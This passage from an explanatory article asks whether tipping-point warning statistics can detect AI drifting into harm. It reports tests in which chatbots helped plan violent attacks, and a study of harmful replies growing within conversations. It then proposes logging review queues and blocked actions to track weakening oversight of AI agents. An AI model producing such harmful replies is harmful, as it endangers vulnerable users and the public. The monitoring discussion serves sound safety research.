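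The evidence from commercial chatbots is indirect because outsiders can't see the vectors. Johnson and Huo point to tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight of ten chatbots helped users plan violent attacks in more than half of their responses. The formula is compatible with that pattern, but so are many other explanations, including weak safety training.

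Johnson and Huo's largest test covers 207,443 chatbot replies in 3,278 conversations, taken from chat logs that Stanford researchers collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of earlier content labelled harmful was the best predictor of whether the next reply would be labelled harmful, with an odds ratio of 4.7. A harmful user message immediately before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7, and conversation length made no clear difference. A strength of the test is that Johnson and Huo had published their theory eleven months before the logs became available.

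However, this test uses the Stanford team's labels and never calculates C, B or D. Its result could also arise without any tipping. Suppose 40 per cent of replies are harmful throughout half the conversations, and 5 per cent are harmful throughout the other half. A high share of earlier harmful replies would then predict another one, even though no conversation had changed. To find a tipping point, researchers would have to show that individual conversations shift from one level to another and tend to stay there.

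In an independent replication, other researchers would choose the phrases before seeing any output, use a large current model, and have people who don't know the predictions judge the answers. They should include many conversations that never turn harmful, to reveal any false alarms.

### Twenty-six points at the frontier

For the AI frontier as a whole, the first obstacle is the length of the record. Since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, only about 26 models have set a new record for overall capability. If the true lag-1 autocorrelation of a series is ρ and there are n measurements, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

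√((1 − ρ²)/n)

For an autocorrelation of 0.5, this is 0.17 with 26 points, much as in a 25-year window of climate data, and 0.03 with 1,000.

An early warning also requires a trend, so an analyst would have to divide the record and compare the parts. Suppose the true autocorrelation rose from 0.5 in the first 13 models to 0.9 in the next 13, a large loss of stability. The difference of 0.4 would be only about 1.5 times its standard error, too little to distinguish from chance. With 500 points in each half, it would be about nine times the standard error. At the present rate, collecting the 300 points needed to measure a single autocorrelation of 0.5 to within 0.05 would take about 40 years.

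More frequent records wouldn't solve the problem. The method depends on observing recoveries from setbacks, but a record can only rise, so a series of records leaves out both. Even with a complete series of test scores, the objections to treating the frontier as a system with a resting state would apply.

### Records that might be dense enough

Logs of human oversight are more promising. A company that runs AI agents could record every hour how many actions are waiting for review, how long reviews take, and how often reviewers block or reverse an action. This would give 8,760 measurements of each in a year.

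The number of measurements can be misleading, though, because readings taken an hour apart are nearly identical if the system takes weeks to recover. The accuracy of the estimated recovery rate depends on how many times the system could have recovered during the record. If recovery typically takes a time τ and the record lasts for a time T, the relative error in the estimated rate is about √(2τ/T), regardless of how often the system is measured.

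| Typical recovery time | Recovery times in a one-year log | Error in the recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 1.5% |
| 1 day | 365 | 7% |
| 10 days | 37 | 23% |
| 100 days | 4 | 74% |

A company could easily notice if a process's recovery time rose from one day to two, but two years of data would barely show a rise from 10 days to 20. The method suits drones partly because they correct themselves so quickly that even a short flight contains many recoveries.

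Based on the drone experiments, van Beers and colleagues recommend logging variables that carry the controller's commands to the system, such as rotor speed, because a controller can mask growing instability by working harder to keep the drone level. For AI agents, the equivalent would be the corrections that people and monitoring software make, such as blocked actions, withdrawn permissions and restarted tasks. These corrections could become larger and take longer to work while the rate of harmful outcomes stayed flat.

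Incident logs are harder to use. Serious incidents are rare, and the number of reports depends on how carefully people look and what they count as an incident. Near misses are more common, and for each one a company could record the time from the first sign of trouble to full containment. Analysts would have to compare incidents of similar severity, since a run of more severe ones would look like slower recovery.

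Companies would also need to start these logs while oversight was working well, and keep the definitions fixed when they changed models or tools. If they waited until reviewers were overwhelmed, they would have no record of working oversight to compare the new data with.
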